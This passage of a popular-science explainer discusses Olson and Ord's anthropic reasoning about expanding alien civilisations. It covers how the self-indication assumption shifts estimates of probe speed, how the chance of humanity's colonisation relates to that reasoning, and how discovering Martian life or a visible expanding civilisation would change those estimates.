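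The effect on speed is even stronger. A person who gives equal odds to top speeds of 10 and 90 percent of light speed should become 99.9 percent sure of the lower one. It seems implausible that anyone could learn so much about spacecraft without testing one, and philosophers dispute the self-indication assumption for reasons like this. Olson and Ord acknowledge such doubts and say that if engineers find very fast probes practical, that would discredit both the prediction about speed and the pessimism about $q$. A thorough search of the sky that found nobody would also cancel the effect on speed, but it would not change the estimate of $q$.

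None of this is much help in predicting whether we will build a lunar mine or a town on Mars, because we couldn't detect anything that small around another star. It is also almost no help in predicting when colonisation would start, because after millions of years a civilisation that set out in 2040 would look the same as one that set out in 3040.

If scientists found life on Mars that had begun independently of life on Earth, $r$ would fall, because life would probably be common. A fall from 0.4 to 0.1 would reduce the 15 percent in the example to 4 percent. But later steps, such as the evolution of intelligence, might still be rare enough to explain the silence. If astronomers saw a civilisation spreading from galaxy to galaxy, they would know that expansion is possible and could measure its speed. But by Olson's calculations, almost any such civilisation would eventually take some of the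 space that humanity could otherwise reach.
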